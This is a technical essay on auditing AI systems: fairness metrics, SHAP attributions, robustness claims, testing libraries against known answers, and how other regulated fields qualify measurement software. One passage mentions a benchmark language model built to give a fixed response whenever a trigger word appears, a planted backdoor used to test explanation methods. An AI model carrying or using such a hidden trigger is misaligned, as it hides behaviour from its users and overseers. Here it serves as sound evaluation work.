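| "Our hiring process gives women and men equal opportunities." | Results for every stage from the advertisement to the job offer, and records of how recruiters use the shortlist |
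| "Our hiring system does not discriminate." | The same evidence for race, age, disability and combinations of these, a review of whether each criterion is relevant to the job, continued monitoring, and a legal judgment |

A fairness library can do the calculations for the first three rows, but the auditor has to obtain a good sample and trustworthy labels elsewhere. The fourth row needs a different kind of investigation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) supplements the calculation that New York requires with reviews of how the organisation controls the risk of unequal outcomes and how it decides which harms to deal with first. Kim and colleagues' process includes interviews with stakeholders, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects.

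Even with more of this evidence, the last claim would not be a measurement, because the legal meaning of "discriminate" differs between countries and people disagree about its moral meaning. A company with evidence for the third row should make the third claim and no stronger one.

### From an attribution to a cause

For example, an applicant with four years of experience is rejected because she scores 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.50. SHAP gives her experience an attribution of −0.15. The safest claim is that this version of SHAP returned −0.15 when run with a stated rule for unknown features and a stated set of background records.

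Before claiming that experience lowered her score more than any other feature did, relative to the average applicant, the auditor should repeat the calculation with other random seeds and other reasonable background records. If experience lowers the score most each time, the finding doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of seed or records. SHAP is still comparing her with an average, though, and she may care about a different comparison.

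A claim about what the model would have done needs a direct test. The auditor changes the applicant's experience from four years to six, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If her score rises to 0.55, the company can tell her that the model would have shortlisted her with two more years of experience and an otherwise identical record. This is a causal claim, but only about the model's behaviour.

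"She was rejected because of her experience" is a claim about the company's decision. A recruiter may have ignored the score or rejected her for lacking a work permit. To support the claim, the auditor would need to know what the recruiter saw, what rules applied and whether a higher score would have changed the outcome. Two more years of work would also have made her older and perhaps improved her test result, so the altered record may not describe anyone she could have become.

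A claim that something had no influence is harder to support. Even if changing the recorded sex never changes a score, sex could still have an influence through data correlated with it or through the recruiters' behaviour. The company would have to rule out both before claiming that sex played no part.

### From failed attacks to a robust system

A robustness test might run four attacks on a road-sign classifier, using 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel. Suppose the classifier still labels 900 of the photographs correctly.

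| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "These four attacks left 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly classified at this budget." | The attacks' versions and settings, and a check that no alteration exceeded the budget |
| "Other attacks within the budget are unlikely to do much better." | Signs that each attack worked properly, and a further attack designed for this model |
| "No alteration within the budget can fool the model on 850 of these photographs." | A certificate for each of the 850 |
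| "The model will do about as well on new photographs." | A random sample of the photographs it will meet in use, and a confidence interval |
| "The system is robust." | Tests with rain, glare, stickers and damaged signs, tests of the camera and the rest of the vehicle, and monitoring on the road |

A certificate firmly supports a narrow claim. A company that wants to make the last claim may learn more from a week of driving in bad weather.

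For all three families of tools, a bad result can disprove a strong claim that a good result couldn't prove. One altered photograph within the budget that fools the classifier disproves the claim that none can. If changing one applicant's recorded sex changes her score, the model uses that field. A low impact ratio is less conclusive, because the employer may have a job-related reason for it.

### Rewriting an audit sentence

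Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's statement that its bias audit had ensured "that our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". As far as they could tell, the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group or state whether any demographic data were missing. The vendor's claim is stronger than the one in the last row of the fairness table, but the published evidence doesn't fully support even the claim in the first row.

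If the vendor had the retrained hiring model's results, and another 250 applicants hadn't stated their sex, it could write:

"In an independent audit of version 4, the tool shortlisted 410 of 1,000 women and 420 of 1,000 men, an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. Another 250 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.78. The audit did not cover race, age or disability, or decisions that recruiters made after the shortlist."

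This version is longer and less suited to advertising, but it lets a customer check the arithmetic, see how much depends on the missing data and ask for the tests that the vendor left out.

### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

Kaye and Dixon warn that poor governance tools can create a "false sense of confidence". Dixon told VentureBeat that most governance tools in use were "kind of limping along", with no established requirements for quality assurance. Yet Kaye also told Hendrix (2024) in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* that the tools' existence was "really positive" and that much of the work behind them was thoughtful.

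Both views can be right, depending on what people do after a tool passes. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools are seriously biased, and an imperfect test catches 12 of them and passes 76 of the other 80. Of the 84 tools that pass, eight are biased, or about 10%, so choosing a tool that passed roughly halves the buyer's risk of getting a biased one. If the buyer also reviews each of the 84 by hand and catches 70% of the biased ones, two or three get through.

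Now suppose the buyer cancels the manual review for tools that pass the test. All eight biased tools get through, compared with six if the buyer had used only the review. The test was informative, but treating it as sufficient left the buyer worse off. An audit with random scores is uninformative because it passes biased and sound tools equally often, so 20% of the tools that pass are still biased.

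One audit under Local Law 144 used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". A reader who trusted that dashboard would have been better off without it. But the law also made employers publish ratios below 0.8 that outsiders would probably never have seen otherwise, and the published counts allowed Gerchick and colleagues to calculate how much the missing data could matter. To get that benefit, regulators should require employers to publish the counts behind every ratio, including the number of people left out.

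## Testing a toolkit against known answers

Even a modest claim such as "the model shortlisted 41% of women and 42% of men" depends on correct code. An auditor can't confirm that the code is correct by running it on a new model, because there is no test oracle for that model. But a developer or an auditor can run the same code on small cases where they know the answer, or at least how the answer should change when the input changes.

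| Kind of test | Where the expected answer comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-computed case | Arithmetic on paper | Faults that don't affect the chosen numbers |
| Full enumeration | A slow, simple program that goes through every possibility | Faults that appear only in large problems |
| Metamorphic test | A rule for how the result changes when the input changes | Faults that obey the rule |
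| Differential test | A second implementation | Errors that both implementations share |

A developer can also test the tests by planting faults in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and checking whether any test fails. If none does, the tests would probably miss the same mistake made by accident. *ShapeFlow* (2020) cites a study in which metamorphic tests revealed 39 of 43 faults planted in classifiers from Weka, a machine learning library. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to image models.

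### Fairness metrics: small tables and planted faults

Bellamy and colleagues point out that many of AIF360's metrics are functions of the confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong predictions. A tester can therefore check a large part of a fairness library with a few small tables.

By default, Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. It should return 0.20 for both the hiring model and the earlier model whose TPR and FPR gaps had opposite signs.

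Two metamorphic tests follow from the definition. Swapping the labels "woman" and "man" shouldn't change the result. Neither should reversing the outcomes, so that "reject" becomes the positive answer in both the recruiters' verdicts and the predictions, because the sizes of the two gaps simply trade places. The table shows what the function would return with each of four planted faults:

| Planted fault | Hiring model | Opposite-signed gaps | Hiring model, groups swapped | Hiring model, outcomes reversed |
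|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Divides false positives by all applicants | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ignores FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Keeps the signs and returns the larger number | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Averages the signed gaps, then drops the sign | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only reversing the outcomes exposes the wrong denominator. The fault changes the hiring model's FPR gap from 0.10 to 0.04, but the larger TPR gap hides the error. A developer who planted this fault would learn that the tests also need a table in which the FPR gap is larger than the TPR gap.

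AIF360's signed metrics need a different rule, because swapping the groups should reverse the sign of a difference and invert a ratio. A test that required these numbers to stay the same would report a fault that doesn't exist.

Duplicating every record should leave all the rates unchanged. Because the hiring data contain exactly 100 women and 100 men, code that treated counts as percentages would return the correct selection-rate gap of 0.20 on the original data, but 0.40 after duplication. Confidence intervals should narrow by a factor of √2 when the data double, so the interval of 7 to 33 points should become about 11 to 29.

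The R package yardstick checks its version of equalized odds against saved output from Fairlearn, once with weighted records and once without, according to the test file on win-builder (2025), a site that builds R packages for Windows. This differential test is useful, but it covers only one dataset. If the TPR gap happens to be larger than the FPR gap in that dataset, a version of the function that ignored FPR would pass.

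### Shapley values: enumeration and functions with known answers

The easiest test of a SHAP implementation uses a model that adds up its inputs. Under the interventional rule, each feature's attribution is its value minus that feature's average in the background data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source explanation library and explains such a model's output for the input (1, 2, 3, 4). With a background of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background records of random values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

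Geada and colleagues use the example to warn users about the choice of background. It is also a good test. The random background should average about 5 for each feature, which would give attributions near −4, −3, −2 and −1. A tester who calculates the actual averages can require an exact match. SHAP's tutorial, *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, has a similar case for trees. Half of its 100 records have a 1 for one feature and an outcome of 1, and all other values are 0. For a record with a 1, that feature should get 0.5 and the other three should get 0.

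But a sum can't expose every fault. Each feature adds the same amount in every order, so wrong weights still give the right answer if they add up to 1. Suppose the code gave the same weight to every set of known features. That is correct for two features, where both weights are ½. With three features, there are four sets to weight for each feature, so each set would get 1/4. If the score is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, the code would return 1/4 for each feature instead of the correct 1/3.

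The tests for kernelshap, an R package, include a harder function that multiplies four features together and adds two others. The test file on win-builder compares the results with output from version 0.47.2 of the Python SHAP library.

For any model with few features, a tester can compute exact Shapley values by going through every subset of features. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a short program written directly from the Shapley formula finishes quickly. The tester can then check faster, approximate methods against the program's results. The program must use the same background data and the same rule for unknown features as the code under test.

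Tests on trained models are less strict. XGBoost's developers test SHAP interaction values, which measure how pairs of features work together, against values calculated from the formula used to generate the data. The trained model only approximates that formula, so the test accepts errors of up to 0.1, including on win-builder, and could miss a small fault.

Another test is to explain two models that compute the same function in different ways. If an attribution describes only what a model computes, the results should match. SHAP's path-dependent method failed this test on the two decision trees described earlier, returning 32.5 and 17.5 for one and 17.5 and 32.5 for the other. A notebook on nbviewer adds a third version of the function, written as a few "if" statements in Python. SHAP's Exact explainer returned 25 and 25 for all three versions.

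### Attacks: a classifier with a known nearest mistake

For most neural networks, nobody knows the smallest alteration that changes the label. For a linear classifier, anyone can calculate it. Suppose a model computes

score = 3a + 4b − 5

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Its Euclidean distance from the boundary is the score divided by the length of the vector (3, 4):

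20 / √(3² + 4²) = 20 / 5 = 4.

The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), so an attack that looks for the smallest change should return a distance just above 4. An attack that returns 5 overstates the model's robustness by a quarter.

The same model also has known answers for other distance measures. If distance is the largest single change, the answer is 20 / (3 + 4), or about 2.86. If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the answer is 20 / 4 = 5, because the smallest attack changes only b, from 4 to −1. An attack that returns 5 when set to use Euclidean distance may therefore be using the wrong measure.

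Some attacks work with a fixed budget instead of looking for the smallest alteration. Such an attack should succeed with a Euclidean budget of 4.1 but cannot succeed with 3.9. If it reports success at 3.9, it must have exceeded the budget or misread the label.

Multiplying all three numbers in the formula by 100 makes a good metamorphic test. The boundary stays where it was, so the distance should still be 4. But the score is now 2,000, so gradient masking will stop an attack that relies on cross-entropy. Another test runs the same input alone and in a batch, and checks that the results match. This would have exposed the batch failure in AttackBench's detailed results for one library.

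A test with a straight boundary can't reveal the silent-success fault, in which PGD returns its last point even if an earlier one fooled the model. A model with one input can reveal it if the model makes mistakes only between 2 and 3 and the attack's loss is highest at 2.6. Starting from 0.5 with steps of 1, the attack visits 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If it stops there, correct code returns 2.5 and faulty code returns 3.5, which the model classifies correctly.

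### XAI-Units: small networks with known behaviour

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that works like a set of unit tests, the small tests programmers write for individual pieces of code. Each test for tabular data pairs an artificial dataset with a neural network whose weights the researchers chose by hand, so they know how the network uses each input. They wouldn't know this for a trained network.

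One network computes a weighted sum. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In a third, the weight of one feature depends on another. The table gives the average error (0 is perfect) of five Captum explanation methods on such networks. The last column uses a different measure, which penalises attributions to inputs that can't affect the prediction.

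| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND | Irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 62.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0 |
| LIME (linear) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0 |

All five were perfect on the weighted sum, so a developer who tested only that case would have found no problems. The gradient methods did poorly on features that cancel each other out, because the cancellation pushes the gradient to zero and both features get no credit. A related method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, had an error of 11.9 on a network where an input of zero carries meaning, because it always gives such an input a score of zero.

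An error in this table may not come from a fault in the code. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet their errors on the AND function were 0.355 and 0.010, respectively. Lee and colleagues attribute poor results like KernelSHAP's to the use of a linear approximation. But with enough samples, that approximation gives exact Shapley values even for a non-linear model, so the cause seems more likely to be too few samples.

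The expected answers also depend on how a feature's contribution is defined. Suppose a credit score equals salary for young clients and three times salary for old ones. An old client with a salary of 2 scores 6 points higher than a young client with no salary. The Shapley formula assigns 4 of those points to salary and 2 to age. A tester could reasonably expect salary to get all 6, but correct Shapley code would fail a test that required this.

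The error of 62.9 comes from the software. In that network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. This can't change the predicted probabilities, so these inputs should get no credit. For example, if an input adds 3 to the scores of both classes, DeepLIFT's recommended normalisation subtracts the average, 3, and leaves 0.

The original DeepLIFT paper recommends this step when users explain the scores, but Captum applied it only when they explained the probabilities. With the step in the right place, the error fell to zero. On trained networks, Captum's unmodified version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on an ordinary trained model would probably have missed the fault.

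The benchmark's image and text tests have less certain answers because they use trained models. One language model had learned to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the more reliable version of this model, removing one word at a time gave the trigger word all the credit, while integrated gradients gave it only 4%. That is good evidence against integrated gradients for this task, but the test favors the removal method because removing the trigger word stops the response.

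Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones. This hardly matters for finding faults in a library, because code that gives a wrong answer on a network with ten inputs is faulty even if the network is unrealistic.

### Metamorphic rules that correct code can break

A metamorphic test is only as reliable as the rule it checks. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME with five rules on datasets of house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models for each dataset and kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine-quality models whose error was within 15% of the best model's.

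Under one rule, if two features are each changed by the same amount, the one with the larger attribution should move the prediction more. In comparisons of the top and bottom features, SHAP and LIME each broke this rule in 6% of cases on the housing data. On the wine data, SHAP broke it in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. Another rule requires the effects of changing the top two features to be roughly proportional to their attributions, and the methods broke it in 33% to 70% of cases.

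Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer failed. Suppose a model computes 2*a* + *b*, and an applicant is 0.5 above average on *a* and 3 above average on *b*. SHAP correctly attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to *a* and 3 to *b*. But raising *a* by 1 raises the prediction by 2, while raising *b* by 1 raises it by only 1. Correct code breaks the rule because SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to the average, while the rule measures how sensitive the model is to a further change.

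The violation rates therefore help someone who wants to read attributions as sensitivities, but they don't measure how often the code is wrong. A test of the code needs rules that follow from the attribution method's definition. For Shapley values, renaming or reordering the features should only rename or reorder the attributions, and a feature that the model ignores should get 0 under the interventional rule.

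### TrustyAI's comparison with the original libraries

Geada and colleagues wrote their own versions of LIME and SHAP for TrustyAI and compared them with the original libraries. They used seven measures of explanation quality on nine combinations of model and dataset, giving 63 comparisons per method. TrustyAI's LIME did better than the original in 36 of these and its SHAP in 37. Both were also faster overall. TrustyAI's SHAP took 4.5 minutes for all nine combinations, compared with 5.6 for the original.

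These results are weak evidence of whether either library is correct. Two equally good programs would each win about 31 or 32 of 63 comparisons, and one could easily win 36 or 37 by chance. A stricter test would have compared the attributions themselves, because two correct versions of KernelSHAP given the same background data should return the same values apart from sampling error.

TrustyAI's LIME differs from the original by design, so their outputs needn't match. It did especially well on resemblance to exact Shapley values, scoring best in 14 of 18 comparisons, but LIME isn't meant to return Shapley values. On credit data, its coefficients varied less from run to run, with a stability index of 72% against 63% and 65% for two settings of the original. Its estimates were therefore more reliable, but this doesn't show that the original code has a fault.

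### What the developers of SHAP and Fairlearn test

SHAP's *Contributing guidelines* call for unit tests with every new feature or bug fix and a review of each change by at least one person. They don't require the expected values in those tests to come from a source outside the library.

An older SHAP test, which the security company Snyk reproduces on its website, checks only that a random forest's attributions and the average prediction add up to the predicted probability within one millionth. The developers have since added other kinds of test. According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.52.0 of May 2026 added more tests of the Exact explainer and a set of baseline SHAP values.

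The same release replaced the layer that connects SHAP's Python code to its compiled code. The release notes credit the change to two developers and an account named "claude". SHAP's guidelines allow contributions written by language models if the contributor discloses this and understands every line. Comparing results with baseline values helps developers see whether such a rewrite has changed them. But if the developers took the baselines from SHAP's own output, the comparison won't reveal errors that were already in that output.

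A test also has to run to catch errors. SHAP's developers switched off their test for causalml, a library for estimating cause and effect, in the March 2026 release and switched it back on in May. The March release notes also list a new notebook for testing the GPU version of the tree method, which the May release repaired.

Fairlearn's reviewers likewise asked for tests before they would accept the option to average the two equalized odds gaps. The hiring model would work for such a test because its result differs between the two settings. The model with opposite-signed gaps gives 0.20 under both, so a test on it couldn't show whether the setting had any effect.

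### Faults that pass the sum check

Checking that attributions add up to the right total takes little computation, works on models of any size, and has caught real problems. Alibi is an explanation library that uses SHAP's code. When its developers ran an older version of the interventional tree method on the Adult dataset, they found that the attributions didn't add up for every person.

The check passes the two trees' attributions of 32.5 and 17.5, but it would also pass −100 and 150, which have the same sum. With ten features, it gives one equation for ten unknowns.

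Adding a loose comparison may not help much. PlexusOne's *Python Validation* describes a version of SHAP written in the Go programming language, which its developers compare with the Python library. The comparison allows each attribution to differ by up to 0.3 because KernelSHAP uses random samples. If the code swapped attributions of 0.20 and 0.30, as in the earlier example, each would be wrong by only 0.10, so both checks would pass.

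### When two libraries share an error

A match between two libraries is strong evidence that they are correct only if different people wrote each one from the definition. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) describes a faster method that keeps TreeSHAP's approach and redesigns its slowest calculations. As expected, the FastTreeSHAP library reproduced SHAP's results for the two trees. An auditor who compared only these two libraries would have seen perfect agreement.

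Libraries can share errors without copying code, as the silent-success fault in four attack libraries showed. A library tested against saved output from SHAP or Fairlearn can also inherit any errors in the version that produced it.

A toolkit can also disagree with a reference calculation without having a bug. A developer on GitHub described a mismatch between a "leaf-based" method and brute-force calculation, and the mismatch was worst when features were correlated. Two correct programs can differ in this way if they treat unknown features differently, so a tester should make sure both use the same definitions before looking for a bug.

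A mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because it covers every input. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) says it gives the first complete proof for an algorithm that SHAP already used whenever people supplied background data. But a proof applies to the algorithm on paper, and the program can still contain a typing mistake or lose precision. Li and colleagues measured large rounding errors in Linear TreeShap, which they point out is theoretically guaranteed to compute the Shapley value.

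### What passing the tests establishes

A library that passes a good set of tests probably computes its documented formula correctly, at least for inputs like those in the tests. Some tests also check definition fit, which requires someone to compare the result with what users take it to mean. Examples are the test with opposite-signed gaps for AIF360's average odds difference and the test with two trees for SHAP's path-dependent rule.

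Estimate reliability and claim support depend on the audit's own data, so tests of the library can't establish them.

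## How other regulated fields qualify measurement software

Car makers, aircraft makers, testing laboratories and drug companies also rely on software whose results they can't fully check. Their ways of qualifying it differ, but most make the organisation that uses a tool responsible for showing that it is fit for the job, even when someone else wrote it.

### Certified answers for statistical software

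NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)*, a set of 58 datasets with known answers for summary statistics, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. Some contain real data, and others contain artificial data designed to make a particular calculation difficult.

A common shortcut for computing variance fails on the numbers 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003, whose variance is exactly 1. The shortcut adds up the squares, subtracts the squared total divided by three, and halves the result. Both quantities in the subtraction are about 3 × 10¹⁸, where standard double precision can store only multiples of 512. Their true difference is 2, so the program returns either 0 or a number at least 256 away from 0.

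NIST certified the linear results by carrying 500 digits through every step, so rounding couldn't affect the answer. For nonlinear regression, it certified the "best-available" solution after at least two algorithms and software packages had confirmed it.

Users run their own software on NIST's data and compare their results with the certified ones. They don't have to submit the program to NIST. Some makers publish their results, as Estima does for its statistics program RATS. Anyone can repeat the comparison after a software update, but the scheme doesn't require it. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) notes that NIST has certified results for only a few of the simplest statistical algorithms. NIST's list doesn't include fairness metrics or Shapley values.

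### Tool confidence levels for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, starts from what could go wrong if a tool failed. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, which applies the standard to the company's own testing program, explains the two ratings involved:

- Tool impact is TI2 if the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither.
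- Tool detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that someone will notice the tool's error, TD2 if there is medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

A TI1 tool has a tool confidence level of TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool's confidence level matches the number of its detection rating, so TD3 gives TCL3. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification. The name is a little misleading, because a high level means users need more confidence in the tool, not that they have it.

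The rating depends on how people use the tool. In NVIDIA's *Software Tool Usage Analysis*, a program that generates outlines of code is TCL1, because the company tests the finished code the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. A program that proves code correct is TCL3, because NVIDIA uses it in place of some of those tests and would probably not notice if it missed a fault.

The user writes a tool evaluation report with these ratings and, if necessary, a qualification report. According to slides from the consultancy Validas, the qualification report identifies the exact tool, its configuration and environment, the people who qualified it, their methods and results, and any known malfunctions. The standard also calls for a confirmation review. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) assigns full responsibility to the tool's user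 and ties each qualification to one application. A supplier can help by providing a kit of documents and test reports. Since the qualification report covers one version in one environment, the user has to establish whether it still applies after an update.

### Qualification levels for aircraft

Aviation has a separate standard for tools, DO-330. A tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to comply. The applicant submits specified documents to the FAA office that certifies the project, and must supply the remaining qualification data on request.

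There are five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out how the level depends on what the tool could do:

| What the tool could do | Level, from the most to the least critical software |
|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 to TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies cutting back other checks | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
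| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 |

When a tool or its operating environment changes, the user analyses the effect of the change. A new operating system can trigger this analysis even if the tool's own code is the same. After the analysis, the FAA circular requires the user to verify again or requalify any verification tool that passed under an older standard.

### Laboratories and drug trials

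Testing and calibration laboratories work under ISO/IEC 17025. Its clause *Control of Data and Information Management* requires a laboratory to validate its information systems before use, and to authorise, document and validate any change to them, including to the configuration of bought software.

NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Software Quality Assurance* (2019) gives measurement laboratories a procedure for validating software. Staff complete a pass-or-fail form and attach their evidence. They can choose from ten methods, including reading the code line by line, comparing two programs that different people wrote, and repeating a calculation by hand. The laboratory's quality manager or director validates the software or has another specialist do it. The laboratory repeats the assessment when it updates the software, moves it or changes the operating system. NIST warns that validating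 one's own work is "extremely difficult" and suggests that small laboratories compare files with each other.

Drug trials offer the closest parallel to AI audits, because many statisticians now use R, an open-source programming language, with packages that anyone could have written. The *Statistical Software Clarifying Statement* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, doesn't require any particular program, but the agency asks companies to document the software in their submission, including its version and build.

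*Developing a Risk-based Approach for Assessing R Package Accuracy*, by Bargo, Manitz and colleagues, describes a proposal from the R Validation Hub, an industry group, for how companies can decide which R packages to trust. Under the proposal, a qualified person assesses a package's purpose, maintenance, use and testing, a similarly qualified colleague reviews the assessment, and the company keeps a report on each package. Whatever the risk rating, the company should test every statistical modelling function in the packages that its staff load directly, preferably against published results. Another program's output can serve as the reference only if both programs are described as implementing exactly the same method. This condition would rule out testing AIF360's average odds difference against Fairlearn's equalized odds difference.

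The proposal treats heavy use as a sign of lower risk. That works for faults that users notice, but an incorrect rate that looks plausible can go unnoticed even after thousands of downloads. Bargo and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for more scrutiny of statistical packages, where bugs are harder to see. They also don't require separate assessment of packages that run only in the background. Under this approach, an auditor would have to test SHAP together with the installed version of XGBoost, whose code calculates some of SHAP's values.

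*Trusting Your R Packages* (Etikala and Duran, 2026) describes how a cancer research centre checked about 200 outside R packages. Validating a single package written in-house can take several months, so doing the same for all of these wasn't feasible. Instead, the centre fixed the versions, collected existing test results for each package, and ran its own checks where necessary. The people leading each study then decide whether a package is good enough for their analysis and document how they will handle later version changes. Etikala and Duran caution that passing these checks doesn't guarantee correct results in every use.

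### A fairness metric in a hiring audit

The ISO 26262 method can be applied to the hiring model. Suppose the company allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points in false positive rate, and the true gap is 10 points. The model should fail, but a library with the denominator error described earlier would report a gap of 4 points, and the model would pass.

Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, decide a tool's impact with two questions. Could a failure put a fault into the product, and could it stop people from detecting one? A metric doesn't alter the model, so the answer to the first question is no. The false pass makes the second answer yes, and one yes is enough for TI2. (A mitigation routine, which changes the data or the model, could do both.)

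The detection rating depends on the rest of the audit:

| Error in the library | What else happens | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a gap that isn't there | The company recounts before accepting a fail | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Hides a real gap | Nobody recalculates | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Hides a real gap | The auditor runs a second library | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Hides a real gap | A second person recounts from the original records | TD1 | TCL1 |

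These ratings are judgments. The second library gets only TD2 because it may share code or mistakes with the first. Reactive Systems' ratings show the same asymmetry. A false report that a requirement has failed gets TCL1, since people investigate reported failures, and a failure that the tool misses gets TCL3, since people tend to accept a pass.

The most serious possible error determines a tool's classification, so a fairness library in an audit without a recount is TCL3. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists ways to qualify such a tool. The user can rely on a record of past use, evaluate the developers' process, validate the tool by testing, or choose one built to a safety standard. Past use is weak evidence here for the reason already given, and AIF360's developers didn't set out to follow a car safety standard. This leaves testing the tool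 against known answers, the method that the paper's project also chose for its existing tool.

DO-330 would be more lenient. A metric that can miss a problem but not create one would need only TQL-5, the lightest level, if the company kept its other checks. If the company used a pass to justify dropping its manual review of shortlists, the metric would fall into a stricter category, which means TQL-4 for the most critical software. ISO 26262's impact rating doesn't separate tools that create errors from tools that miss them. DO-330's classification is useful for a hiring audit because it takes into account how the company relies on the result.

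The simplest approach for a fairness rate is to recount 200 records, which takes minutes and lowers the tool confidence level to TCL1, where no qualification is needed. Attributions and attack results can rarely be checked this way. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) makes a similar point about machine learning tools in cars, which may need TCL2 or TCL3 because their errors are hard to detect by other means. Auditors should therefore spend most of their qualification effort on explanation and attack libraries.

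### What a qualification file would hold

Slides hosted by the compiler project LLVM (2025) list what a car maker records about a tool, including its intended use, configuration, known issues and expected behaviour under abnormal conditions. A file for the hiring audit could follow the same pattern:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Measuring gaps in TPR and FPR between women and men when the model makes a yes-or-no decision |
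| Version and dependencies | Fairlearn 0.13, with the exact versions of Python and every package that it loads |
| Settings | Equalized odds difference, "worst_case", groups compared with each other |
| Reference results | 0.20 for the hiring table and 0.20 with the outcomes reversed, with the date and the tester's name |
| Known defects and limits | No interval unless the user asks for one; the largest gap tends to be too high when groups are small |
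| Unusual input | What the function returns if a group contains no qualified applicants |
| Past audits | Who decides whether to rerun them after a repair, and how soon |

The last entry covers what the auditor does when a release repairs a fault. The auditor should first check whether any past audit used the affected function with the affected kind of data. If so, the auditor should rerun those audits with the repaired version and tell everyone who received a report whose conclusion has changed. Thirty days might be a reasonable deadline for audits that people still rely on.

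This is possible only if the auditor has kept the predictions, outcomes and group labels, or at least the counts. If the error was a wrong denominator, the auditor can use the counts to correct the old report without running the model. To correct a faulty SHAP value, the auditor also needs the model and the background records. Where privacy law limits how long an auditor can keep applicants' records, the company may have to keep them and rerun the audit under supervision.

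### Whether AI testing rules require this

ISO/IEC 17025 also covers tests that aren't physical measurements. A laboratory seeking accreditation for AI tests would have to validate the systems that process its test data, including any fairness library. Laboratories may treat common commercial packages as sufficiently validated, which could be a loophole. NIST's procedure narrows it by still requiring the laboratory to evaluate the package's calculations, because the supplier may have designed the package for a different use.

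Most AI audits take place outside accredited laboratories, and DO-330 doesn't automatically apply to them. Its drafters meant it for any industry, but AdaCore, which makes programming tools for safety-critical software, explains that an industry's own standard has to state that DO-330 applies, define which tools need qualification and say how to choose the qualification level. An auditor working to an AI standard from ISO/IEC or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, or in a programme run by NIST or the UK government, should look for these provisions. A general requirement to use "appropriate tools" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't specify who must test the library or what happens after a fix.

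### Who should pay for it

Volunteers who give away a fairness library can't be expected to fund its certification. If validating one package takes one person three months, validating 200 would take that person 50 years. A rule requiring maintainers to certify their own packages would probably make some of them abandon their projects, leaving auditors with fewer and older tools.

The established schemes mostly place the duty to qualify software on its user. Under FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a medical device manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software has to assess the developer's work and decide what further checks its own intended use requires. An AI auditor is in a similar position. The auditor charges for the result, knows how the client will use it, and needs only a few functions, whereas AIF360's maintainers would have to qualify every metric for every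 possible use.

Auditors can also share the work of qualifying tools. The R Consortium has announced a group to design a common repository of R packages vetted for regulated use. Auditing firms could likewise share reference results and lists of defects, and each firm would add its own intended use and settings. Companies can also sell qualification as a service. Ferrous Systems announced in *Officially Qualified* that the certification body TÜV SÜD had qualified Ferrocene, the company's open-source version of the Rust compiler. The qualification documents are public, and Ferrous Systems charges for signed copies and support. Its *What is Ferrocene?* also lists access to known problems as a benefit of subscribing. This would suit audits badly, because people affected by an AI system need to be able to see the defects in the tool used to clear it.

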